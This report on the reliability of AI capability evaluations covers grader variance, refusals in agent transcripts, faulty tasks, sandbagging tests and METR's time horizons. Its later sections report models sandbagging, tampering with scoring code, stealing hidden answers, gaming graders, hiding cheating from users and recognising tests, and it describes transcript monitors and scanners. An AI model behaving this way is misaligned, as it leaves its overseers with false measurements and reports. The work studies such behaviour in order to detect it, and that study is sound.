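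Averaging over the three graders reduced the standard error by 38%. Messing also projected the cost and precision of 360 designs, taking as the baseline a single grading of each of the 141 items:

- Keeping the cost the same but using fewer items and more graders reduced the standard error by 9%.
- Using three wordings and three graders, with no repetitions, reduced it by 49% at nine times the cost.
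- Using five wordings, three graders and eight repetitions reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

The gains levelled off after about 1,000 gradings. Repetition helped little because the formula divides repetition noise by everything else in the design, and the 141 items had already removed most of it.

With only three graders, one unusual grader could produce much of the variance. Messing refitted the model three times, leaving out a different grader each time, and the item-by-grader interaction stayed among the largest contributors. This suggests that the interaction doesn't depend on any one grader, but it doesn't show how large the main grader effect would be with a different panel.

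Averaging also helps only to the extent that graders make different mistakes. If all three missed a dangerous instruction hidden in technical language, the average would be wrong despite its small standard error. In a dangerous capability test, one biologist's verdict on a protocol may deserve more weight than the agreement of three AI models.

### Checks against answer keys and people

MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, has an answer key, so it doesn't need graders. Messing used a pool of 200 questions to compare three strategies for allocating a fixed number of calls. The first asked the model each question three times with the same wording. The second asked each question once and used the remaining calls for more questions. The third followed the decision study.

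The decision study's strategy added more questions first, since differences between questions made up 43.4% of the variance, and then added new wordings when the questions ran out. At large budgets, its typical error was half that of the first strategy. Part of this advantage comes from the limit of 200 questions, because the other two strategies had nothing useful to add after reaching it. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often face a similar limit, as they can't quickly write another hundred realistic attack tasks. Rewording the existing tasks is then an easy way to get some of the missing precision.

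On MMLU, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value 91–93% of the time, while the TEE intervals contained it at least 98% of the time. The TEE intervals were thus a little wider than necessary, which is safer than being too narrow when deciding whether a model has stayed below a threshold.

The gap was larger on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. Three AI graders scored 4,676 of these matches under five wordings. As in the invented example, the usual intervals became less reliable with more matches. When Messing drew samples of 100 matches, they were about as reliable as they should be, but with samples of 2,000 they contained the target only 79% of the time. The TEE intervals contained it at least 95% of the time at every sample size.

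The target in that test was the average over all 15 combinations of grader and wording. A good interval therefore showed that the sample predicted the whole panel's average, but that average could still be wrong. The human votes are a separate check on the panel's accuracy. When graders rated each answer from 1 to 5, the averaged ratings agreed with the human vote in 74.9% of matches without a tie, compared with 67.0% for a single grader. When graders picked a winner directly, averaging raised the figure from 68.3% to 71.9%. Averaging made the verdicts more accurate as well as more stable, but they still disagreed with about a quarter of the human votes. Some of that disagreement is probably unavoidable, since people disagree with each other about which answer is better.

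A last experiment compared AI labels for political propaganda with the consensus of nine human coders. Labels that varied more with the settings were more often wrong, with a correlation of 0.68 in absolute value. An evaluator with limited expert time could therefore send the expert the items on which the AI graders disagree. The evaluator should also send a random sample of the items on which they agree, because errors that all the graders share produce no disagreement.

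### Why prompts sometimes matter far more

Messing cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting choices alone changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. This seems inconsistent with prompts accounting for less than 0.5% of the variance.

Sclar and colleagues, however, changed the format of the questions given to the tested model, whereas Messing's safety experiment changed the wording of the graders' instructions and kept the task and output format the same. The figures also measure different things. Sclar and colleagues' 76 points is the gap between the best and worst formats in the most extreme case, and such a gap tends to grow as researchers try more formats. Messing's share of variance measures how much results typically vary across a handful of wordings, relative to everything else that varies.

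In Messing's experiments, prompts mattered more when they went to the tested models. On MMLU, prompt wording contributed 14.7% of the variance of the average, and the interaction between wording and model contributed another 13.8%. The interaction is a problem for comparing models because a wording can suit one model better than another. Messing also cites Haase and colleagues, who studied creative tasks in 2026 and attributed 41% of the variance to the choice of model and 36% to the prompt.

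The main source of error depends largely on where a test leaves room for judgment. A program checks M's capture-the-flag answers, so differences in scores must come from the tasks, the instructions to M and M's own variability, not from grader disagreement. M's written attack plans have no single right answer, so the graders could easily be the largest source of error. An auditor who knew only the AILuminate result would misidentify the main source of error on the capture-the-flag test.

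A source's share of the variance also depends on the design. In the invented example, the grader effect makes up 44% of the variance of the average with one grader and 25% with four, although the graders are no more consistent. A small share can therefore mean that the source hardly affects the scores, or that the evaluator has already averaged most of its effect away.

Temperature had little effect on the average in the safety experiment. Messing also cites a 2024 study by Renze and Guven that found no significant effect on problem-solving accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1. Temperature may matter more for pass@k, where one success is enough. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which could produce an occasional success even if the average stays the same.

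### Limits for dangerous capability tests

Messing's main experiments don't include dangerous capability tests or agents working through long tasks. Each score comes from one answer or one comparison. When M attacks a network over hundreds of steps, a small difference in its instructions might change an early decision and everything that follows from it. The method also can't separate the variation caused by a model's reasoning traces, so it includes that variation in the remainder. The experiments therefore give evaluators a way to measure the error on long tasks, but no estimate of its size.

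TEE treats the graders and the tested models separately, so its calculation omits any interaction between them. Some graders may favour the style of a particular model, and this bias would not cancel out in a comparison between models.

The formula also assumes that items are independent once it has accounted for the listed effects, which may not hold. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. They found that some items remained correlated after accounting for the abilities the items were supposed to measure. If ten of M's tasks all depend on the same trick, they provide less information than ten independent tasks, so dividing by N makes the standard error too small.

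Shares of variance from one test are also hard to apply to another, because they depend on the base rate, or how often the usual verdict occurs. A yes-or-no verdict that is "yes" with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). This is 0.056 at 94% and 0.25 at 50%, so at 50% there is over four times as much variance to divide among the sources. Dangerous capability tests often have success rates near zero for weak models and much higher ones for the next generation, so the same graders could account for quite different shares of the variance in the two generations.

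The shares also depend on the scale of measurement. Messing calculates them in plain probabilities, where a rise from 1% to 2% is the same size as a rise from 50% to 51%. On a logistic scale, the first rise is much larger. In the earlier version of the paper, switching to that scale raised the item-by-grader share in the safety experiment from 44% to 87%. The item-by-grader interaction was the largest component on both scales, so the ranking of the sources seems more trustworthy than the percentages.

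TEE deals with variance much better than with bias. If every prompt wording in the experiment fails to draw out what M can do, the scores will agree closely but all be too low. The resulting narrow interval could give a developer more confidence than no interval would. That is a reason to publish it with the record of how hard the evaluator tried.

### What to record

Most published benchmarks give readers too little information to estimate any of this. Messing surveyed 13 widely used benchmarks and studies in which AI models label data. Only four gave ordinary confidence intervals, and those accounted only for the choice of items.

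Evaluators should keep the exact text of every prompt they tried, for both the tested model and the graders, with the score each produced. An average over the wordings isn't enough. If M scores 20% under four wordings and 60% under a fifth, the average is 28%, but an attacker would use the fifth. Evaluators with more than one grader should report each grader's scores separately, because opposite shifts can cancel out in an average.

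The record should also include the sampling settings for both the tested model and the graders: the temperature, number of repetitions, reasoning effort and exact model version. A product name alone does not identify the version. MT-Bench, an older conversation benchmark, uses a name for its grader that has pointed to different versions over time, so two people who run the same code in different months may use different graders. Messing also cites Yuan and colleagues, who in 2025 traced differences of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero to hardware, numerical precision and batch size. Evaluators who run a model themselves can record these details, and those who use a company's service can at least record the provider and date.

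For graders, the useful record is each grader's verdict on each item. Many reports give only an agreement statistic, which doesn't show whether the choice of grader affects the score. Suppose two graders mark 100 of M's plans as pass or fail and agree on 94. If the first grader passes all six disputed plans and the second fails them all, M's score differs by six points depending on the grader. If each grader passes three of the six, the scores are identical, and the graders disagree only about which plans are dangerous. Near a threshold, evaluators would need to decide which grader is right in the first case, while the second may need no more than a note.

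Item-by-item records are useful for more than studying graders. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many faults in a benchmark cannot be diagnosed from its overall score, and they have started a public repository, OpenEval, for item-by-item results. One check they describe, taken from educational testing, flags items whose scores correlate weakly or negatively with performance on the rest of the test. If weak models pass one of M's tasks and strong models fail it, the answer key may be wrong, or the answer may have leaked into some models' training data.

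Jiang and colleagues also want the questions and responses published, which would be reckless for a test on biological weapons. But the verdicts can be published separately, in a file that lists only item numbers, prompt numbers, graders, repetitions and verdicts. This file would contain no dangerous instructions, and for the design with 100 plans and four graders it would have only 400 lines. An outsider could use it to recalculate the score without any one grader or to re-estimate the grader variance. Someone would still have to read a disputed plan to find out which grader was right.

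The record should also name the people who ran the test. When Hardy and colleagues applied generalizability theory to the leaderboard, the contributor behind a model explained about 9% of the variance relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture did. In their data, "contributor" covers the source of a submission, its documentation and unseen differences in training, so the figure doesn't show that contributors ran their tests differently. Readers can investigate whether they did only if the record names who produced each result.

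## Refusals, faulty tasks and test awareness: what transcript reviews found

A reader who has only M's passes and failures can't tell whether M tried a task and failed or never tried it. The transcripts usually show which happened. They can also show that a task was impossible, or that M suspected it was being tested.

### UK AISI's review of 6,390 transcripts

In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* (2025), Jerome Wynne and Cozmin Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed all 6,390 transcripts from a cybersecurity evaluation in which nine models attempted each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks ten times. The models' two developers are identified only as A and B, and each developer's models are numbered from oldest to newest, A1 to A4 and B1 to B5.

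The setup was much like M's, with a ReAct scaffold, a budget of 2.5 million tokens and no limit on guesses. The models had five tools: a command shell, Python, two reverse-engineering programs and a tool for submitting flags. If a model sent a message without using a tool, the scaffold automatically prompted it to continue.

The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

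The reviewers first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks, looking for bugs and for signs that a better setup would have helped. They then calculated descriptive statistics for the transcripts, such as the number of messages, the tools each model used and the length of its commentary. Finally, they searched for particular features, using keywords and an AI model that labelled messages one at a time.

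Reading the transcripts revealed refusals by B4 and B5, and the message counts showed how common they were for B4. Most transcripts contained between 100 and 800 messages, but about 30% of B4's contained around 800. In those, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", typically entered in the flag submission tool. The scaffold treated each refusal as a wrong guess and let the model continue. B4 used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt.

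The reviewers calculated the percentage of each model's messages that included a tool call, as a sign of whether the model was working the way the scaffold intended. This statistic would have hidden the problem with B4, whose rate was close to the ideal 100% because submitting an apology counts as using a tool.

A1, B2 and B3 gave up more gradually. They started the task, then wrote messages declaring it impossible, asking for help or telling the user what to do next. One of A1's farewell messages began "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration". On ten tasks that no model solved, these three models wrote more long messages as the attempt went on, and they called tools less often where the messages were long. AI labelling classed between 20% and 60% of messages from B1, B2 and B3 as saying that the task was unsolvable, asking for more information or giving the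 user instructions.

These soft refusals are harder to interpret than B4's apologies. A model that admits it has run out of ideas has failed, but one that stops early with most of its tokens left might have succeeded with a firmer prompt. The reviewers thought different prompts might get the models to use their tools more, but they did not test this.

They also found that the reasoning effort setting had little effect on some models. They had set it to "high" for every model with a reasoning mode and allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens per message. B4 and B5 used about as many reasoning tokens as ordinary output tokens, while A3 and A4 used hardly any. Both A3 and A4 wrote reasoning as comments in their Python scripts, so the low counts don't prove that they worked without thinking. But a report that gave only the setting would have misled readers, who also need the number of reasoning tokens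 used.

### Why the pass rate hid the refusals

The 55% is a pass@10 figure, so how much refusals lower it depends on how they are distributed across tasks and attempts. If a model solves a task in half of its genuine attempts, refusing 30% of the time at random only lowers its chance of at least one success in ten from 99.9% to 98.7%. For a task it solves in one genuine attempt out of ten, the chance falls from 65% to 52%. If the model instead refuses all ten attempts at 30% of the tasks, it scores zero on those tasks, even if it could solve them.

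An auditor therefore needs the number of refusals on each task as well as the total. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that it could not tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had not attempted, and that B4's true pass rate might be much higher.

Refusals may also have lowered B5's score of 55%, which tied for the highest in the evaluation. A keyword search found a standard refusal phrase in 10% of B5's transcripts and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31%. The review does not establish how many of those attempts would otherwise have succeeded.

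### How to count a refusal

Take a model that makes 100 attempts, of which 28 succeed, 42 fail and 30 end in refusal. An evaluator can report:

- 28 / 100 = 28%, if refusals count as failures
- 28 / 70 = 40%, if the evaluator drops the refusals
- between 28 / 100 and 58 / 100, or 28% to 58%, if the evaluator assumes nothing about them

All three scores come from the formula (28 + 30r) / 100, where r is the share of the refused attempts that would have succeeded if the model had cooperated. Counting refusals as failures sets r to zero. Dropping them sets r to 40%, the success rate on the other attempts, and r is 100% at the top of the range.

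Dropping refusals assumes that the model refuses easy and hard tasks equally often. If it mostly refuses the most realistic attacks, which also tend to be the hardest, then r is below 40% and the 40% figure is too high. If it refuses only after it has found a way in and seen what the exploit would do, then r is above 40% and the figure is too low.

The 28% figure is right for a claim about a member of the public who uses the model as sold and accepts its refusals. An attacker who can get around the refusals could do better, and a developer with a threshold at 40% can't tell from these attempts whether the model is below it.

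The evaluator can narrow the range by repeating the 30 refused attempts with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If nine of them succeed, the score is 37%. Removing the safeguards might change the model in other ways, so the evaluator should publish both sets of counts.

Soft refusals widen the range again. If the model abandoned 10 of the 42 failed attempts early, and the evaluator also makes no assumption about how those would have ended, the upper limit rises to 68%. OpenAI asks evaluators to say whether refusals affected the results and how many samples they compromised. Separate outcome codes for hard and soft refusals let readers accept one adjustment without the other.

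### Tasks that no model could pass

An evaluation can also underestimate a model that cooperates fully. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agent logs, compared their findings with reports from evaluators such as METR and UK AISI, and sorted the problems into 15 threats to an evaluation's credibility. These fall into three groups: the score may not measure the capability accurately, the capability may not transfer to real use, or unsafe behavior may not show up in the score. The table gives examples from each group.

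| Threat | Effect | Example from logs |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up answers | Score too high | Hacking agents found the flags in online write-ups |
| Shortcuts | Score too high | Coding agents read the future fix in a project's version history |
| Tampering with the test | Score too high | Agents changed the scoring code so that it reported success |
| Sandbagging | Score too low | OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty |
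| Missing or broken tools | Score too low | Installing missing Python packages raised a cybersecurity score by 10% |
| Faulty grading | Score too low | A bug in METR's HCAST tasks hid part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance |
| Refusals scored as failures | Score too low | The refusals in UK AISI's review |
| Quality that the test ignores | Poor guide to real use | Maintainers would reject half of the coding solutions that pass SWE-bench |
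| Recurring obstacles | Poor guide to real use | Pop-ups and CAPTCHAs stopped web agents whose other skills had improved |
| Costly actions | Hidden by the score | Agents refunded or charged customers more than double the right amount |

Kirgis and colleagues then looked for faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test from the company Sierra. Its agents work through many steps with tools and a program grades them, as in dangerous capability evaluations, though it isn't one itself. An AI model plays a customer who wants to change or cancel a flight. The agent under test has to talk to the customer, look up and edit bookings in a database, and follow the airline's written policy.

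The test reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. This is stricter than pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it suits an airline, which needs an agent that gets bookings right every time. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues had results for 13 models on 50 tasks. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. The second pattern is suspicious because a more capable agent may fail by following a policy that the answer key violates. Two AI judges then compared the logs with the policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

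They judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. In nine, the answer key violated the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, such as an upgrade tool that changed the price of a ticket but not the cabin.

Removing the faulty tasks raised the models' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. Those tasks made up half of the test, so the average on them must have been 2 × 20.8 − 40.0, or 1.6%. Almost no agent could pass them reliably, so they lowered every score without measuring much.

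The new figure is more trustworthy than the old one, but it may be somewhat too high. The search started from tasks that agents failed, so it was more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that give credit for bad work. Kirgis and colleagues also removed the faulty tasks instead of repairing them, and nobody knows how the agents would have done on repaired versions.

In a dangerous capability evaluation, faults like these could make a threshold impossible to reach. If 25 of M's 40 exercises were unsolvable, a perfect model would score 37.5%, below the developer's 40% threshold.

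Experienced evaluators have faulty tasks too. Besides the HCAST bug, METR (2026) described an overhaul of the tasks behind its time-horizon estimates. It removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and updated 53, together 40% of the set, usually because of a confusing description, a scoring error or a task that was easy to cheat on. For 13 of the updated tasks, METR changed only the estimate of how long the task takes a person.

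### What reasoning traces added to Apollo's sandbagging test

A model that deliberately underperforms can produce the same low score as a broken task. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes GPT-5 underperforming in tests to avoid losing capabilities, and its *Scheming research* lists strategic underperformance among the findings for a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

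Apollo looked for the same behavior in GPT-5.5, and OpenAI published the results in its April 2026 model report. The test compares the model's accuracy under two conditions. In one, the model learns that a high score might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release, which gives it a reason to do badly. In the other, it has no such reason. Lower accuracy in the first condition would be evidence of sandbagging.

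GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in both conditions on two versions of a question-and-answer test. On a third test, it scored 99.6% even when it had an incentive to stay below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model in Apollo's evaluations that did not sandbag on any task of this kind.

The reasoning traces complicated the result. In the third test, 52% of samples with the incentive and 0% of those without it showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. In some traces, the model even identified the test as one for sandbagging or deception.

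So there are two possible explanations for the 99.6%. GPT-5.5 may have no inclination to sandbag, or it may have answered correctly because it recognized the test. The answers alone would have suggested only the first. The 0% also points to a design flaw. The incentive itself seems to have revealed that this was a test, so the two conditions differed in the model's suspicion as well as in its incentive.

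GPT-5.5 also answered correctly almost every time when it gave no clear sign of recognising the test, which is somewhat reassuring. Its overall accuracy was 99.6%, so 0.4% of all samples were wrong. Even if all of those errors fell in the 48% of samples in which the model voiced little or no suspicion, its accuracy there would still be 1 − 0.4 / 48, or 99.2%.

That argument depends on the traces being complete, which nobody can guarantee. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, Apollo found that the model expressed awareness of being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. According to the report, this difference is ambiguous because the newer model may notice tests less often or may only mention them less often.

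The 43% is also hard to reconcile with April's report, which gave 22.1% for GPT-5.5 across all of Apollo's samples. A different checkpoint, mix of tests or definition of awareness could explain the gap, so anyone comparing such rates needs to know all three.

Knowing that a model suspected a test also doesn't show how the suspicion affected its behavior. On one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that thinks a sandbagging test is measuring its coding style may behave just as it would have if it hadn't suspected a test. OpenAI used an AI monitor to rate how badly reasoning about being tested undermined OpenAI's own evaluations, but noted that the rating relies on interpreting the trace and does not establish a cause.

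Better evidence would come from changing the test until the model stops suspecting it is being tested, then checking whether its answers change. OpenAI comes close to this by replaying real conversations with the new model in place of the old one, and found very little reasoning about grading or monitoring in these replays. This method would be difficult to use for dangerous capabilities because few real users ask for help with a biological weapon.

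Traces are worth having despite these limits. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. UK AISI found that, in messages to users, GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or left out forbidden shortcuts that it openly called cheating in its reasoning. But UK AISI had full traces for that model and not for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4, so it advised caution about comparisons that rely on traces.

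### Is the reading worth its cost?

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that an evaluator with a fixed budget should spend the money on more tasks or more attempts. According to UK AISI's figures, labelling ten failed attempts from each of the nine models cost about £30 for each statement the labelling model looked for, or 33p per transcript. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 for one statement and £21,000 for ten. The true cost would be lower because successful attempts are shorter.

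Kirgis and colleagues reply that money is better spent on reading a few logs closely than on extra runs. This is true for B4, because extra attempts would have produced the same share of refusals. Extra tasks are a better use of the money once an evaluator has ruled out such faults and mainly faces sampling error. The simplest check, counting the messages in each transcript, was enough to expose B4's refusals without an AI reader.

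### Checking the AI scanners

With thousands of transcripts to cover, reviewers rely on scanners, which are programs or AI models that search logs for a pattern. Scanners make mistakes of their own. The seven-step guide by Dubois and colleagues is largely a method for finding those mistakes, and it uses refusals as its example:

1. Define the purpose. The researchers wanted to know whether they could trust low scores on a set of hacking tasks.
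2. Organise the logs in a database, with details such as the model, the task and the score.
3. Read some transcripts. The researchers found models that called steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.
4. Narrow the question to something visible in a log, in this case explicit and indirect refusals.
5. Build the scanner and try it on a few transcripts.
6. Compare its labels with labels from people.
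7. Use the results, for instance by rerunning the refused attempts.

The researchers used an AI scanner to sort each transcript into one of four classes: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. It replaced a keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which did not work well enough because models word refusals in many different ways. The scanner reads whole transcripts, since a model may refuse at the start and cooperate later. UK AISI's reviewers had found labelling one message at a time more reliable, but that method can't distinguish a brief objection from an abandoned task without a further step.

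A researcher labelled 400 samples by hand to validate the scanner. The scanner's F1 score for detecting whether the model refused at all was 0.998. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that the scanner flags, and reaches 1 when both are perfect. The scanner also chose the right one of the four classes 99% of the time.

This is a very good result, with some weaknesses. Only one person labelled the samples, which Dubois and colleagues justify by arguing that refusals are fairly objective. The guide names GPT-5 as the scanner and gives scores for Claude Sonnet 4, although it advises repeating the validation whenever the scanner's model changes. After reviewing the errors, the researchers widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include models that abandon a task as unsolvable, then tested the revised scanner against the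 same labels. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a final check on samples not used to refine the scanner.

High accuracy on refusals doesn't carry over to harder judgments. On τ-Bench Airline, the AI judges had to decide whether a task was faulty, which meant comparing a policy, a database and an answer key. Measured against the researchers' own list of 25, Kirgis and colleagues report:

| Judge | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
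|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The judges missed only one or two faulty tasks each, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 sound tasks and Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine. Their flags are useful for deciding what a person should read, though deleting every flagged task would have thrown away many good ones.

False alarms are a bigger problem when the behavior is rare. Suppose M cheats in 8 of 400 attempts, and a scanner catches 95% of real cases but also flags 5% of innocent ones. It will flag about 8 real cases and 20 false ones. Reporting that M cheated 28 times would be badly wrong, but a person could read all 28 transcripts in a reasonable time. Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading a sample of the transcripts the scanner did not flag, since nobody would otherwise notice the cases it missed.

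The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* presents ready-made scanners for refusals, test awareness and calls to missing tools. Calls to missing tools are the easiest to detect because they return a standard error message. Test awareness is much harder, and Dubois and colleagues list how best to detect it as an open question for the field.

### Reading for what one expects

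A scanner's accuracy score does not measure the bias people introduce when they choose which transcripts to read and what to look for. UK AISI's reviewers read failed attempts for signs that the models could have done better, and Kirgis and colleagues started from tasks with suspiciously low scores. Both approaches tend to produce reasons to raise a score. A reviewer who reads only successes, looking for cheating, will tend to find reasons to lower it. A developer who wants its model to stay under a threshold could choose to review only successes and honestly report everything it found.

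The simplest protection is to read samples of both successes and failures and report how often each problem occurs in each group. Dubois and colleagues add that the people labelling transcripts should not know the scanner's verdict or the result the researcher hopes for. Researchers who check their own scanners should at least shuffle the samples. An "other" category in the scoring guide also helps reviewers record problems that nobody anticipated. The UK AI Security Institute admits that its manual review lacked such a protocol.

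A second team can test how much the result depends on the reviewer. Researchers at Amazon had separately checked the same 50 airline tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues learned of that work only after finishing their own. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues had flagged. The teams agreed about 41 tasks and disagreed about nine, even though both had the policy and the answer key. Kirgis and colleagues published a verdict for every task, with a short reason for each fault they found, so a reader who sides with Amazon on the nine disputed tasks can recalculate the scores.

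## METR's GPT-5.6 Sol result and the treatment of cheating attempts

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated its time horizon, METR's usual measure of what a model can do. From the same attempts, METR got about 11 hours under one rule for scoring cheating and over 270 hours under another. This is a far bigger difference than in τ-Bench Airline, where removing the faulty tasks roughly doubled the average score.

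### The 50% time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model takes or how long it can work alone.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the task's length:

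p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h and b are the values that best match the attempts.

If the invented model M has h = 2 hours and b = 1, its chance of success is 80% on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

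The curve averages over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator therefore learns much less from six attempts at one task than from single attempts at six tasks.

METR warns that time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, The Decoder reported.

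### Three horizons for one model

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In some of these attempts, the model got hold of hidden tests or answers.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
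|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the standard method put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An estimate of 270 hours would have put it far ahead of both.

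METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research and development, or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based these judgments on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

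The trend is weak evidence, because an evaluation is supposed to detect a model that departs from it. The benchmark scores are better evidence, but METR's post doesn't list them, and a model that cheated on METR's tasks may have cheated on those too. METR's conclusion is plausible, since the 270-hour figure depends on giving full credit for stolen answers. But a reader has to trust METR's judgment for most of it, and OpenAI had the right to review the post under a non-disclosure agreement.

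### Why discarding widened the interval

Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. A hypothetical example shows how much damage this can do.

M attempts 30 tasks six times each. Ten of the tasks take a person 15 minutes, ten take an hour and ten take 16 hours. Without cheating, M passes 54 of its 60 attempts at the 15-minute tasks and 48 of 60 at the one-hour tasks. It cheats in all 60 attempts at the 16-hour tasks, and the automatic grader passes every one. The last column of the table shows what the horizon would be if M had passed two more, or two fewer, of the 15-minute attempts.

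| Treatment of the 60 cheating attempts | 16-hour results in the fit | 50% time horizon | With two more / two fewer short passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 0 of 60 | 1.8 hours | 1.8 / 1.7 hours |
| Discard | none | 10.7 hours | 4.6 / 52 hours |
| Count as successes | 60 of 60 | none, because success does not fall with length | none |

Once the evaluator discards the 60 attempts, the remaining data come from task lengths at which M nearly always succeeds, so the 50% point is an extrapolation. Changing just two results out of 120 then moves the horizon from 10.7 hours to either 4.6 or 52 hours. Better performance on the 15-minute tasks produces the lower figure, because M's success then falls more steeply between 15 minutes and an hour and the curve reaches 50% sooner.

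Counting the 60 attempts as failures makes the estimate stable only by assuming that M could not have done any of the 16-hour tasks without cheating. If M could have done some of them, 1.8 hours is too low, and the narrow spread does not reflect that error. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours has the same limitation.

The extrapolation also depends on the shape of the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, but rose almost linearly outside that range. An evaluator left with mostly short tasks could therefore fit a curve that is too flat and get a horizon that is too long.

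The treatment of cheating seems to affect time horizons much more than other sources of doubt do. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (November 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting the cheating attempts as successes instead of failures multiplied the horizon by about 24 or more.

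The gap was narrower for GPT-5.4, which METR added to its published estimates in April 2026. Its horizon was about 5.7 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, as Smith reported on gentic.news, and about 13 hours when they counted as successes. Even with this smaller gap, whether a model crosses a threshold of, say, ten hours could depend on how cheating attempts are counted.

### How often models cheat

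In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman published the results of CAISI's search through the logs of its past agent evaluations. They sorted the cheating they found into solution contamination, in which the model accesses information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

| Test | What the model did | Logs with a success due to cheating |
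|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Found answers online | at least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Looked up a later version of the code | at least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | at least 0.2% |
| CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | Caused the required effect without using the flaw | at least 4.8% |

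These rates are too low to change most scores by much, but they are averages, and the rates varied widely between models and tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, all the successful grader gaming came from o4-mini, which did it on 5 of 498 tasks (1%). On CVE-Bench, which has only 15 tasks, several models exploited the same few loopholes. A model that always exploits loopholes in three of those tasks can score 20 points too high.

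The rates also cover only successful cheating attempts. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common. Every model it examined tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and some did so on most of their attempts, but no guess was right. An evaluator who reports a cheating rate needs to say whether it includes failed attempts. These don't affect the score, but they may indicate how the model will behave once a loophole works.

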